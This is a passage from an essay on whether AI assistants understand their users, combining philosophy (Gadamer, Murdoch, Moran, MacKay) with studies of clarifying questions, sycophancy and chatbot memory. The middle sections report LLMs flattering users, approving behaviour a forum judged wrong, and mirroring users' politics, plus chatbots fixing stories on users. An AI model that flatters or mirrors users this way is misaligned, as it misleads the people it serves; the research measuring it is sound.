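Only the last of the 25 experiments tested asking the other person. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion, on a scale from −3 to 3. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

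| Strategy | Average error | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 |
| Asking about all of them | 0.88 | 8.6 |

People unsurprisingly predict an answer better after hearing it, although the partners had replied in words that the predictors still had to turn into numbers. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues expected this because they had chosen statements on unrelated subjects. Those who had asked were also no more confident than the others. Across all the strategies, people thought they had got about 14 answers exactly right, when they had got about 6.

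These experiments measured accuracy about feelings, lies and preferences, so they don't refute Bailey's view that empathy gives a special grasp of how an emotion makes sense. They suggest that someone who wants to know what Mira thinks should ask her, and that people who imagine themselves in her position can be confident and wrong. An LLM that has read many accounts of working life may make the same mistake if it writes about her reasons without asking.

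### Whether LLMs ask

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test called *UserBench* to find out whether LLM assistants ask about what they don't know. A simulated user wants help planning a trip but starts with a vague request, then reveals preferences gradually and often indirectly. Someone who wants a direct flight might say only that their schedule is tight. The assistant can ask questions and search for options before it recommends any. On average, the LLMs' recommendations fitted everything the user wanted only about 20 per cent of the time, and even the best LLMs uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by asking questions.

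Those LLMs are now out of date, and the result is better evidence of how they tended to behave than of what such systems can do. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, traces this tendency partly to how developers train LLMs. If training rewards each reply separately, a clarifying question earns less reward than an immediate answer because it doesn't yet solve anything. Wu and colleagues instead simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarded the replies that led to good outcomes. In a study with 201 people, users of the resulting LLM were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time on their tasks.

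*UserRL* (2025), a follow-up to *UserBench*, used simulated users to train LLMs as well as to test them. The LLMs had to learn from examples of good interaction before rewards produced lasting improvement. So LLMs can learn to ask more and better questions. But all of this work rewards asking because it helps with a task, so it would not lead an assistant to ask Mira why she keeps refusing if her answer wouldn't change the letter.

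### What a habit of asking shows

A test of curiosity should therefore include questions whose answers wouldn't help the assistant with any task. Researchers could give the assistant a limited number of turns and vary whether Mira's answer would change the letter, help only with some later request, or make no difference to any task. They could then check whether its questions are specific to her by giving them to other users, as Ahn and colleagues did with predictions. "How do you feel about that?" would suit anybody, while "Would you take it if someone else did the ranking?" is worth asking only of someone with a history like Mira's. The assistant should also use the answer later, and stop asking if she makes clear she doesn't want to talk about it.

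An assistant that did well at all this could reasonably be called curious in the practical sense, and its picture of Mira would probably improve. Concern for her would need separate tests, including some in which helping her means disappointing her, since an assistant can seem caring just by agreeing with her.

The assistant might still not care about Mira at all. Training that rewards good questions will produce them whether or not anything matters to the system. But this doesn't prove that nothing matters to it. Children learn from their parents to ask how their grandmother is, and nurses learn on courses how to ask about pain. Many of them also care about the answer, and some came to care through the habit of asking.

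We can judge a person's interest in us by more than what they say. If a new manager who has just been on a management course asks Mira how she is finding the work, she might wonder whether he means it. She can see whether he still asks in the week before a deadline, when listening to her means missing an evening with his family. Her AI assistant will ask at any hour, and nobody knows whether it gives anything up by doing so.

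## Testing whether a system has a standpoint of its own

Suppose Mira's assistant asks why she keeps refusing, and she tells it that ranking her friends for dismissal would be wrong. It can save this as a fact about her and use it to write better letters. Her oldest friend might tell her she's mistaken, because somebody will rank the team anyway and probably do it worse. The friend treats her remark both as information about Mira and as a claim about ranking people that could be true or false.

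In *Truth and Method* (Gadamer, 1975), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) argues that we understand people only if we are willing to take what they say in this way. The book is mostly about how we understand old texts, which he compares with how we understand one another.

### Three ways of relating to a person

Gadamer describes three ways of relating to another person. In one, which he calls "knowledge of human nature", we look for what is typical in people's behaviour and use it to predict what they will do, often for our own purposes. The actuary who puts Mira in a risk band relates to her like this. Gadamer, following Kant, objects that this way of relating treats a person merely as a means.

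Another way of relating to people is to claim to understand them better than they understand themselves. We acknowledge the other as a person and take an interest in what is unique about them, but we have decided beforehand what their words mean, so nothing they say can count against our view of them. Gadamer finds this in charity and welfare work, and between teachers and pupils. A welfare worker might know a client's history in detail and be kind to him, yet hear each of his complaints as another sign of his difficulties. In *On the Hermeneuticus I as a Presupposition of Ethical Hermeneutics*, Rohden (2022) compares someone who relates to others this way to a demagogue, who enters into people's world to control them.

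Gadamer thinks the best way to relate to another person is with openness, which means letting them really tell us something. We have to be ready to accept some things that go against us, even though nobody is forcing us to.

An ambitious user model comes closest to claiming to know people better than they know themselves. Microsoft promised that Copilot would remember "who you are". If Mira says the ranking is wrong, and her assistant attributes this to the risk aversion in its notes, it can explain her objection without considering whether she is right. Research on digital twins tries to move from modeling types of people to modeling individuals. In Gadamer's terms, success would take a system beyond knowledge of human nature without making it open to anyone. The match with Gadamer's account isn't exact, since a system can predict an individual without acknowledging her as a person.

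Other people sometimes know us better than we know ourselves. If Mira is partly afraid of conflict, her friend may notice before she does. Noticing it first does no harm as long as the friend still considers that Mira might be right about the ranking.

### Putting a view at risk

Gadamer thinks openness requires having opinions of our own. He calls them prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made before we have examined everything that bears on the matter. A prejudice in this sense is like a court's provisional verdict, and it may well be true. We can't understand anything without some prejudices, and we usually notice them only when something provokes them. When another person's words make one of ours questionable, we put it at risk by testing it against what they say, rather than simply dropping it and adopting theirs.

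Mira's argument can't overturn a listener's view about ranking friends if the listener has none. A listener who does whatever Mira wants isn't open either, and Gadamer calls such a person "slavish".

In his example, someone reading a letter normally believes the news in it, and treats it as merely the writer's opinion only when they can't accept it as true. By contrast, an examiner in an oral exam, or a doctor in some conversations with a patient, talks to someone just to find out where that person stands. The examiner may learn exactly what a candidate thinks about the French Revolution without any chance of changing their own mind about it. A memory feature resembles the examiner when it saves "Mira thinks ranking her friends is wrong", which stays true whether or not ranking them is wrong.

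Gadamer holds that understanding someone means first understanding what they are talking about, and only secondarily what they in particular think. This order seems wrong for some conversations. When Mira describes how much she dreads the next offer, she isn't asking anyone to check a claim. Mehmel, in *Possibility of Hermeneutic Conversation and Ethics*, also doubts that we can separate the subject from the person so neatly. People often say "You don't understand me" when someone has only disagreed with them about something they care about.

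A more practical reason to want a reader with views of their own is that someone whose whole picture of Mira comes from Mira will repeat her mistakes about herself and have no way to notice them.

### Whether the stronger party absorbs the weaker

Gadamer describes successful understanding as a "fusion of horizons". A horizon is everything someone can see from where they stand, and it moves as they do. When two people come to understand each other about something, each sees more than before.

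Critics have suspected that one party usually absorbs the other. *The fusion of horizons* (Yılmaz, 2022) describes three versions of this criticism. Jürgen Habermas thought that Gadamer's reader gives in to tradition too easily. Emilio Betti feared instead that readers would project their own meaning onto the text. Jacques Derrida saw a wish to master whatever is different, and he called it violence to reduce another person to a part of one's own life.

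Yılmaz replies that fusion is more like a game that moves back and forth without either player controlling it. In a real conversation, each side tries to bring out the strength of the other's argument, and they arrive at a view that neither held at the start. This describes conversations that go well, but it is less reassuring about unequal ones. Mira's manager could discuss the post with her in this spirit, and she might still give in because he decides who keeps their job.

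The philosopher Robert Bernasconi imagined someone who rejects the conversation by saying, "You don't know what I'm talking about." He wrote that women say this to men, and the poor say it to the rich. A listener who insists that they must have some common ground has already failed to listen. Mehmel accepts much of this criticism when it is applied to texts, because a book can mean only what its reader is able to imagine. But a living person can object to a bad reading and keep objecting. Mehmel also argues that treating someone as beyond understanding assumes in advance that she has nothing to teach us. It is better to take her protest as a demand to try again.

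Like the book, a user model can't object. Once the assistant has written "risk-averse" in its notes, Mira can dispute the label only if she finds it. So a system that works from notes about her is more likely to fit her into its own categories than one that asks her.

With a flattering assistant, the absorption goes the other way, since whatever view it had disappears as soon as Mira states hers. Being the stronger party doesn't help her much, because she learns nothing new from the conversation.

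### Grounds that don't come from the person

A reader has an independent standpoint towards Mira if the reader can disagree with her and has grounds for doing so that don't come from her. Many of the relevant facts will come from her, but the reader's judgement must rest on more than the fact that she believes something or wants to hear it.

Her opinion can still be evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her friends would rather have Mira rank them than a stranger, and Mira says they wouldn't. She knows them well, but she also dislikes the task, which may make her readier to believe this. Say there is an 80 per cent chance that she would say it if it were true, and a 40 per cent chance if it were false. The assistant's 70 per cent should then fall to:

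(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

If Mira repeats herself more angrily, she has added very little evidence, and the figure should stay close to 54 per cent. If she says that two of them told her so on Friday, it should fall further. An assistant that lowers the figure to 10 per cent because she is annoyed, or that ignores what she heard on Friday, has no independent standpoint on this question.

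LLMs have often failed simple tests of this kind. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which LLMs gave a correct answer and then changed it when the user asked, "Are you sure?" In other experiments, LLMs agreed with a belief more often when the user stated it in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else. The first-person wording added no evidence for the belief, so the LLMs were responding to whose belief it was. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user.

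### Was I wrong?

Sycophancy is harder to measure when there is no correct answer. Cheng and colleagues, whose method Jain and colleagues borrowed, used the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. In 42 per cent of cases, LLMs approved of behaviour that the forum had judged inappropriate. Cheng and colleagues describe this as excessively protecting the user's "face", the good image that people try to maintain in front of others.

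Those tests gave the LLM no information about the user beyond the story. Jain and colleagues studied what happens when an LLM has a long conversation history with the user. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for the text questions they would normally ask an LLM. Each student had one long conversation with it, averaging 90 queries over 10 days.

The researchers then took ten stories from the Reddit forum in which readers had found the writer at fault, and had ChatGPT rewrite them so that any student could plausibly have sent them. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" Five LLMs answered each one, sometimes with no other information, sometimes with a student's whole conversation, and sometimes with a memory profile, which was an LLM's summary of the student based on that conversation. Another LLM, GPT-4o,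 judged the replies, counting one as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5 per cent of the time.

The table gives the percentage of replies that were sycophantic when the LLM had no context, and the estimated change in percentage points when it had information about the student.

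| LLM | No context | With the conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |

The percentages without context are hard to interpret because the forum can be wrong and the rewriting removed details that may have influenced its readers. We also don't know how often the students' friends would have told them they were wrong. The changes are better evidence because the story stayed the same and only the information about the user differed.

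Two other results suggest that the LLMs' flattery didn't depend on insight into the person. When Jain and colleagues gave the LLMs long stretches of unrelated conversation with no details about the student, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality, had the students rate the descriptions, and found no significant link between accuracy and sycophancy. The large effect of the memory profiles may also come partly from the accompanying prompt, which told the LLM to personalise its reply.

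All five LLMs are now out of date. The researchers also built their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the ones in commercial products. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, didn't become significantly more sycophantic when given either kind of information about the user, so the problem isn't inevitable. But even without context, it found no fault with the user in 41 per cent of its replies.

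### Mirroring someone's politics

Besides agreeing that a user behaved well, an LLM can present a subject from the user's point of view, perhaps without endorsing it. Jain and colleagues also studied this behavior, which they call perspective sycophancy. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and taxes. Each student saw two explanations per subject in random order, one written with the student's conversation as context and one without. The student rated how close each was to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4.

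On average, having the conversation made no significant difference, though students rated the two explanations differently in 48 per cent of pairs. The effect depended on whether the LLM could work out the student's politics. Each LLM wrote a short description of the student's political views, and the student rated its accuracy from −2 to +2, with 0 if the LLM had declined to guess. Students found the description at least somewhat accurate in 45 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. They generally thought both LLMs had guessed their personality better than their politics.

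For each extra point of accuracy in describing a student's politics, Claude Sonnet 4's explanations were 0.20 points closer to the student's views, and GPT-4.1 Mini's were 0.12 points closer. Students whose politics the LLM described very accurately therefore got explanations closer to their own views than students whose politics it couldn't guess, by about 0.40 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

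This is a modest correlation in a small sample. It may also be harmless in some cases, since someone who asks for one example of a policy may be glad to get one they like. But it matters for the question of understanding, because here a more accurate picture of the person went together with less independent explanations. A test that rewards only accuracy would treat the better guesses as progress and miss the reduced independence.

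At a panel discussion described in Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring’*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that other people's disagreement is frustrating but healthy because it "grounds you to reality", whereas chatbots will say whatever people prefer. She is right about the value of disagreement, but her claim about chatbots is too strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least some fault with the user in 70 per cent of its replies when it had no context. Worryingly, much of that criticism disappeared when it received a profile of the user.

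### Three assistants for Mira

When Mira asks for help with her letter refusing the post, an assistant can rightly polish it without giving an opinion on her career, as a good secretary would. The test comes when she asks what it thinks, for example about whether her friends would be better off if she took the post. An assistant that only ever polishes what she says will work out which answer she is hoping for and supply good arguments for it.

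A company might try to correct this by telling the assistant always to challenge the user. That assistant would urge Mira to accept when she wanted to refuse, and to refuse when she wanted to accept, so its answers would depend on her wishes just as much as the flatterer's do. Jain and colleagues suggest gentler remedies, such as having an LLM offer other perspectives when it detects too much agreement, or explain both "yes" and "no" when someone asks whether they were wrong. These might well help users, but a system could do either without having a view of its own.

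A third assistant points out that if Mira refuses, the firm will bring in a manager from another site, who will rank the team by last year's output. Her friend Tom took four months' leave that year to look after his father. The manager won't know this, so Tom will rank near the bottom. The assistant therefore thinks her friends would be better off if she took the post. Its reasons concern Tom and the ranking, and they would be just as good if Mira had wanted the post all along.

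A single answer wouldn't show which assistant Mira has. Researchers would have to vary what she hopes to hear independently of the relevant facts, for example by having the firm offer the ranking to a colleague who knows the whole team well. The last three columns show how each assistant would answer her question.

| Who ranks the team if Mira refuses | Answer Mira hopes for | Flatterer | Contrarian | Assistant with reasons |
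|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside manager | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside manager | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusted colleague | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trusted colleague | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The flatterer and the contrarian each give the well-founded answer half the time. Only the assistant with reasons changes its answer when the facts change and keeps it when Mira's hopes change.

The answer must not depend on what she wants. If she had asked whether she would enjoy the job, what she wants would be relevant, and an assistant would be obtuse to ignore it.

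Gadamer's openness also requires the assistant to be willing to change its view when Mira gives it a good reason. She might reply that several people on the team have told her in confidence about illnesses and debts. If she ranked them, she would have to use what she knows or pretend not to know it, and nobody would confide in her again. The assistant hadn't considered this. It could reasonably conclude that she shouldn't take the post, but still think that somebody must tell the new manager about Tom, and offer to help her write to him. If she had said only that her mind was made up, the assistant should have written the refusal she asked for without pretending to agree.

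### Whether the view belongs to the company

One might object that the assistant has no view of its own about Tom. A company chose its training text and decided which replies to reward, so when the assistant disagrees with Mira, she is hearing the company's view.

That wouldn't make the view Mira's, so she could still learn something from it. But a call-centre worker who reads out company policy isn't expressing a standpoint of their own, even if the policy is sensible. We would want to know whether the assistant is doing more than reading from a script. Nobody at the company has heard of Tom or thought about how four months' leave affects a ranking by output. If the assistant can apply a general idea of fairness to his case, see what follows, and give it up when Mira shows that it leads to a bad result, the company's instructions alone don't explain the answer. In the same way, a law student's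 argument about a new case is her own, even though her teachers taught her the law.

The objection is stronger where the company's interests are involved. An assistant might judge Mira's employer impartially but its own maker leniently, so researchers should also ask it about disputes between users and the company. Training can also make an assistant give way to its users. Jain and colleagues note that earlier work often attributes sycophancy to training LLMs to give the replies people prefer, since people like agreement. In that case, the assistant's makers caused its lack of a standpoint towards Mira, whether or not they meant to.

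A company can also replace an assistant's views overnight with an update. Mira's friend may change their views too, but usually for reasons they could give her. If the assistant thought on Monday that Mira should speak up for Tom and on Tuesday that she should stay out of it, with nothing relevant happening in between, it would be hard to say the view had been its own.

### Where people get their standpoints

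Human views also come from other people, so if a standpoint had to owe nothing to anyone else, no human would have one. Mira may have learned loyalty from a mother who lost her job because a friend informed on her. Gadamer writes that "history does not belong to us; we belong to it", and that we understand ourselves through our family and society long before we start to examine ourselves.

So getting its views from training and from other people's writing doesn't disqualify an LLM. On Gadamer's account, what matters is whether someone puts their inherited views at risk when they meet a person who sees things differently. An assistant can do something like this within a conversation, as it does when Mira tells it about the confidences. But the conversation doesn't alter the network that produced its first opinion. A memory feature may save her argument, and the assistant may take it into account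 the next time she writes.

If Mira convinces her friend that nobody should rank people who have confided in them, the friend may act differently when their own firm asks them to make such a list. But even if she convinces the assistant, it will probably give its original opinion to the next engineer who asks about a post like hers, unless the company trains a later version on what she said.

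## Testing whether a system's judgement of a person can be revised

Mira's friend can change their mind about whether she should take the post, and also about Mira herself. The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) described the second kind of change in her essay "The Idea of Perfection", which *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* (Maden, 2024) quotes at length.

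A woman whom Murdoch calls M looks down on her daughter-in-law, D. She finds D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always childish. M hides all this and treats D impeccably. She could easily settle into the belief that her son "has married a silly vulgar girl". But she admits that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and tells herself, "Let me look again". She gradually comes to see D as "not vulgar but refreshingly simple", spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than childish.

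D has not changed her behaviour. Murdoch allows that D may have moved abroad or died, so M has nothing new to observe. M already knew how D talked and dressed. She revised the terms she used to describe D's speech and dress by making an effort to be just.

A fair revision need not be a kinder one, although all of M's new words for D are kinder than her old ones. *Iris Murdoch*, a study of Murdoch's moral thought, explains that she identified goodness with seeing people undistorted by how we fear, expect or would like them to be. By that standard, a mother-in-law who adored D might have to look again and admit that D was rude. An AI assistant may have no fears to distort its view of Mira, but it can describe her as the typical engineer it expects, or as the person she would like to be.

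### Moving between two wrong answers

Suppose Mira's assistant considers two explanations for her refusals. It gives "fears failure" a probability of 0.9 and "prefers technical work" a probability of 0.1. Then Mira spends a weekend redesigning a bracket for fun, which is three times as likely if she prefers technical work. The probability of that explanation should rise to:

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25

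Another independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 0.5, and after four such pieces it would reach 0.9. The assistant would have responded correctly to everything it learned and reversed its opinion of Mira, but it would still be wrong. She refuses because she doesn't want to rank her friends for dismissal. That reason isn't on the list, so the assistant gives it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero times anything is zero.

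A careful designer would add "some other reason" to the list, with a probability of 0.05. Suppose Mira then accepts a similar post without the ranking duty. If her acceptance had a 5 per cent chance under either listed explanation and a 50 per cent chance under "some other reason", the probability of "some other reason" rises to about 0.34. That gives the assistant good grounds to look for a new explanation, but the calculation doesn't provide one.

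An LLM can write any sentence, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of stereotypes as Grundy was. It might read Mira's history and suggest loyalty to her friends as a reason without any help. One could also argue that with a long enough list, every redescription would be an ordinary update. That works in principle for Mira, because her possible reasons lead to different predictions.

It works less well for M. If "vulgar" and "refreshingly simple" both lead her to expect that D will skip the formalities, then seeing D skip them favours neither description. M changes her mind after realising that jealousy has influenced her choice of words. A statistician might treat M as a biased source and discount her judgement, but that would only make M less sure that D is vulgar, and she would still have to find a better description.

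### When a denial counts as a symptom

Suppose Mira finds the note and tells the assistant that she isn't afraid of failing. The assistant might assume that people who fear failure deny it 90 per cent of the time, while people who don't fear it deny it only 60 per cent of the time because they are more willing to admit to a doubt. Under those assumptions, her denial raises the probability that she fears failure from 0.9 to about 0.93.

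This isn't always unreasonable, since people with a drinking problem often deny it. But if a denial raises the probability, an admission must lower it. Here, an admission would lower it to about 0.69. The assistant should expect a denial with probability 0.87 and an admission with probability 0.13, so its expected probability after hearing her answer is:

0.87 × 0.93 + 0.13 × 0.69 ≈ 0.90

Under the rules of probability, if one answer to a question would strengthen a belief, the opposite answer must weaken it. An assistant breaks this rule if it treats Mira's denial that she is afraid as defensiveness and her admission as a confession, because it then counts both as evidence of fear. Nothing she says about her fear can correct it. Gadamer's welfare worker, who hears every complaint as another sign of the client's difficulties, makes the same mistake.

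Researchers could test for this by giving an assistant the same history many times. In some runs Mira would deny the fear, in some she would admit it, and in the rest nobody would ask her. If the assistant's average confidence is higher when she denies the fear and also when she admits it than when nobody asks, she can't correct its reading by answering. Researchers could also ask the assistant beforehand what would lead it to drop the explanation, and then supply that.

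### How much say Mira has over what she means

Mira's account of her own reasons normally counts for more than a bystander's. People often misreport their own thinking, which weakens the explanation that she can see into her own mind and the bystander can't.

The philosopher Richard Moran gave a different explanation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks Mira whether she believes that ranking her friends would be wrong, she decides by thinking about the ranking and what it would do to them, rather than by searching her mind for signs of the belief. Her answer has authority because the belief is hers to form and defend, even if she is a poor observer of herself.

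Moran contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone, but who doesn't conclude that they betrayed her when she considers what they did. She can report the attitude as she would report somebody else's, but she can't express it as her own view of what happened. Moran thinks something is missing from her self-knowledge even if the analyst is right.

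When Mira says, "I refuse because it would be wrong," she is taking a position, and anyone can ask her to justify it. An assistant that responds only by adjusting a probability is treating her statement merely as evidence about her.

Her authority covers what she believes, intends and means by her words, as far as these are up to her. It doesn't extend to how she comes across or whether she will keep a resolution. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop. The decision is his to make, but his past relapses are still evidence about what he will do tonight.

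Mira's authority also doesn't rule out a motive she has overlooked, such as a fear of conflict, which could exist alongside her moral objection. An assistant that listened to her properly might therefore add her reason to its account and keep part of its earlier reading.

### Porridge or prunes

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, thought a prediction has a different status for the person it concerns than for everyone else. He argued for this in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", a 1960 paper in *Mind*, and summarised the argument in a talk, *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960).

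MacKay assumes for the sake of argument that the brain works entirely by cause and effect, and that nobody's beliefs can change without some change in their brain. A super-scientist could then examine Mira's brain and calculate in complete detail how she will come to refuse the fourth offer. If he keeps quiet, he may be right. But if he shows her the calculation and she believes it, her new belief changes her brain, which no longer matches his description. She would therefore be wrong to believe the description, even though it was correct for him.

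The scientist might instead describe the brain Mira will have once she believes him. The blog post *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011) sets out MacKay's answer. The adjusted description would be true if Mira believed it but false if she didn't, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. Neither the original description nor the adjusted one gives her a prediction that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

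*Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) says that a forecast of an eclipse can claim the "unconditional assent" of anyone who accepts the astronomy behind it. A complete forecast of Mira's decision can claim the assent of silent onlookers, but not Mira's own.

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay gives the example of telling someone that they are about to choose porridge over prunes. Once we tell them, our prediction becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act". A contrary person will choose prunes. An obliging person will choose porridge, so our prediction may turn out to be correct, but only because we told them.

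According to JLS, the philosopher William Hasker objected that the scientist can include his own announcement in the calculation. If the scientist correctly works out that Mira will believe him and refuse, she doesn't seem to have the power to prove him wrong. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what she is psychologically able to do with what she is rationally obliged to accept. This is a good reply if freedom means only that no prediction obliges her to accept it. It won't satisfy Hasker, who thinks a free action can't have a sufficient prior cause.

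MacKay's argument is useful even if that dispute isn't settled, though it strictly applies only to complete descriptions of the brain. Telling people predictions doesn't generally make them false. Mira can hear the rough forecast "You'll probably refuse again", agree with it and then refuse. But the forecast doesn't settle whether she should refuse, because having refused three times isn't a reason to refuse again.

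*Machines, Brains, and Persons* (MacKay, 1985) extends the point to conversation. When two people each form a picture of what the other wants and are open to what the other says, a complete forecast of either must include what the other is thinking. Neither can therefore treat such a forecast as settled, and they decide their joint future by talking. MacKay thought it an open question whether an artificial system could embody a conscious person.

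An assistant that keeps "fears failure" in its notes and allows for it in every letter without telling Mira is in the position of the silent scientist. If it tells her, she can object, or she can agree and decide to do something about it. The psychiatrist David Cooper wrote in New Left Review that people who realise what the probabilities about them are can act "improbably". If Mira takes the next post to overcome her fear, the note may have been right until she read it. A test that only scored predictions would count the note as an error, even though the assistant might have helped her by sharing it.

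Telling someone a prediction can also be a way to manipulate them. At MacKay's talk, a listener asked about a scientist who writes down one prediction and tells the subject another, knowing how the subject will react. MacKay replied that the scientist couldn't claim that what he told the subject ought to be believed. A firm that assures Mira that everyone expects her to accept may be doing the same thing.

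### A divorce that explained everything

*Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes what happened after Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told an AI chatbot that he and his wife had separated. He had earlier told it that he had a wife and three children, and he mentioned the separation so that it would leave her out of a trip it was planning. When he asked for help with his schedule, the chatbot suggested that the divorce might be stretching him too thin. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it linked his stress to the divorce. He told it that he hadn't asked for its opinion on his divorce "at every chance", but he says it "wouldn't let go of it".

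The chatbot had updated its information correctly. Del Rosario's marriage was ending, and that may well have affected his work. But the chatbot used this fact to explain almost everything, and he couldn't persuade it to stop. He eventually used separate chatbots for separate parts of his life. This is one man's account, without the chat logs. People also explain almost everything about recently divorced friends by the divorce.

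The article also describes Mike Taylor, a British consultant living in New Jersey. He once told a chatbot that he was an expat, and it later recommended a bar where he could get a "proper pint". He had moved to America partly because he preferred American dive bars. The chatbot had recorded that he was British but misjudged what that meant to him.

Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, says in the article that chatbots build a story about a user out of such facts and then present the story to the user as fact. "They can box you in," she says. If Mira's assistant keeps suggesting that she fears failure, she may start to believe it and turn down things she would otherwise have tried. The note would then predict her behaviour better because the assistant had influenced her.

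### How a fear of failure gets into the notes

We know something about how ChatGPT comes to store such judgements. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat histories of 80 people in Europe and the United States who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. The histories of 65 of them contained saved memories, 2,050 in total.

Dash and colleagues searched the message before each ChatGPT memory for phrases such as "remember" or "note that". They found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4 per cent. The search may have missed requests worded differently, but the share is so low that ChatGPT probably still created most of the memories without being asked. OpenAI's rules allow it to save useful details without a request.

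About 52 per cent of the memories contained something psychological, most often a desire or goal. One memory, very close to the note about Mira, was that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

Most of the memories reflected the conversations they came from. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each memory with the user's history. It rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana.

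These ratings compare memories with the users' words, and nobody asked the users whether the memories were true of them. Someone may say the night before an interview that they are terrified of failing, and not feel that way a week later. The history that GPT-4o used also included earlier memories. Dash and colleagues suggest that these may influence later ones. If so, a hasty judgement could seem better supported over time simply because the system kept building on it.

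The study covers the notes that ChatGPT saved with its "bio" tool, so the proportions may differ now that a background process also writes memories.

### The cyclist with the broken leg

Researchers have mostly tested whether assistants can keep facts about a user up to date. LongMemEval, a 2025 benchmark, includes cases where the user explicitly contradicts an earlier statement. PersonaMem-v2, from the same year, tests whether an assistant picks up preferences the user only hints at.

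Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, combined these difficulties. In one of their examples, a user says that he cycles to work every day. Months later he mentions that he has broken his leg playing basketball. He never says that he has stopped cycling, but an assistant should work out that he can't cycle to work for now. Chao and colleagues generated 400 such cases with LLMs, had human experts check them, and buried the two relevant conversations among many unrelated ones. They then tested each system in three ways:

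- **Direct question:** does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **False assumption:** since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Ordinary request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of responses that took the change into account. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, and Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM themselves.

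| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that the old information was out of date when asked directly, but usually went along with it when a request assumed it was still true. Newer LLMs may do much better.

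LightMem's records help explain how a system can have the right information and not use it. When the later conversation came in, LightMem found the matching old memory among its three closest results in 60.5 per cent of cases. But it classified only 3.3 per cent of those old memories as needing a change, so the old and new memories stayed side by side. As each new conversation arrives, CUPMEM keeps an old memory, marks it as out of date, replaces it, or records that the current situation is unknown. This improved results greatly, though CUPMEM still failed most of the ordinary requests.

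Some of the benchmark's correct answers are debatable. In one case, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday, and it would be more sensible to ask. The assumptions the benchmark treats as false are debatable too. If a real user said, "Since I ride every day," this would be newer evidence than the broken leg, and he would know better than the assistant whether he was cycling again. A good assistant would mention the leg and let him explain.

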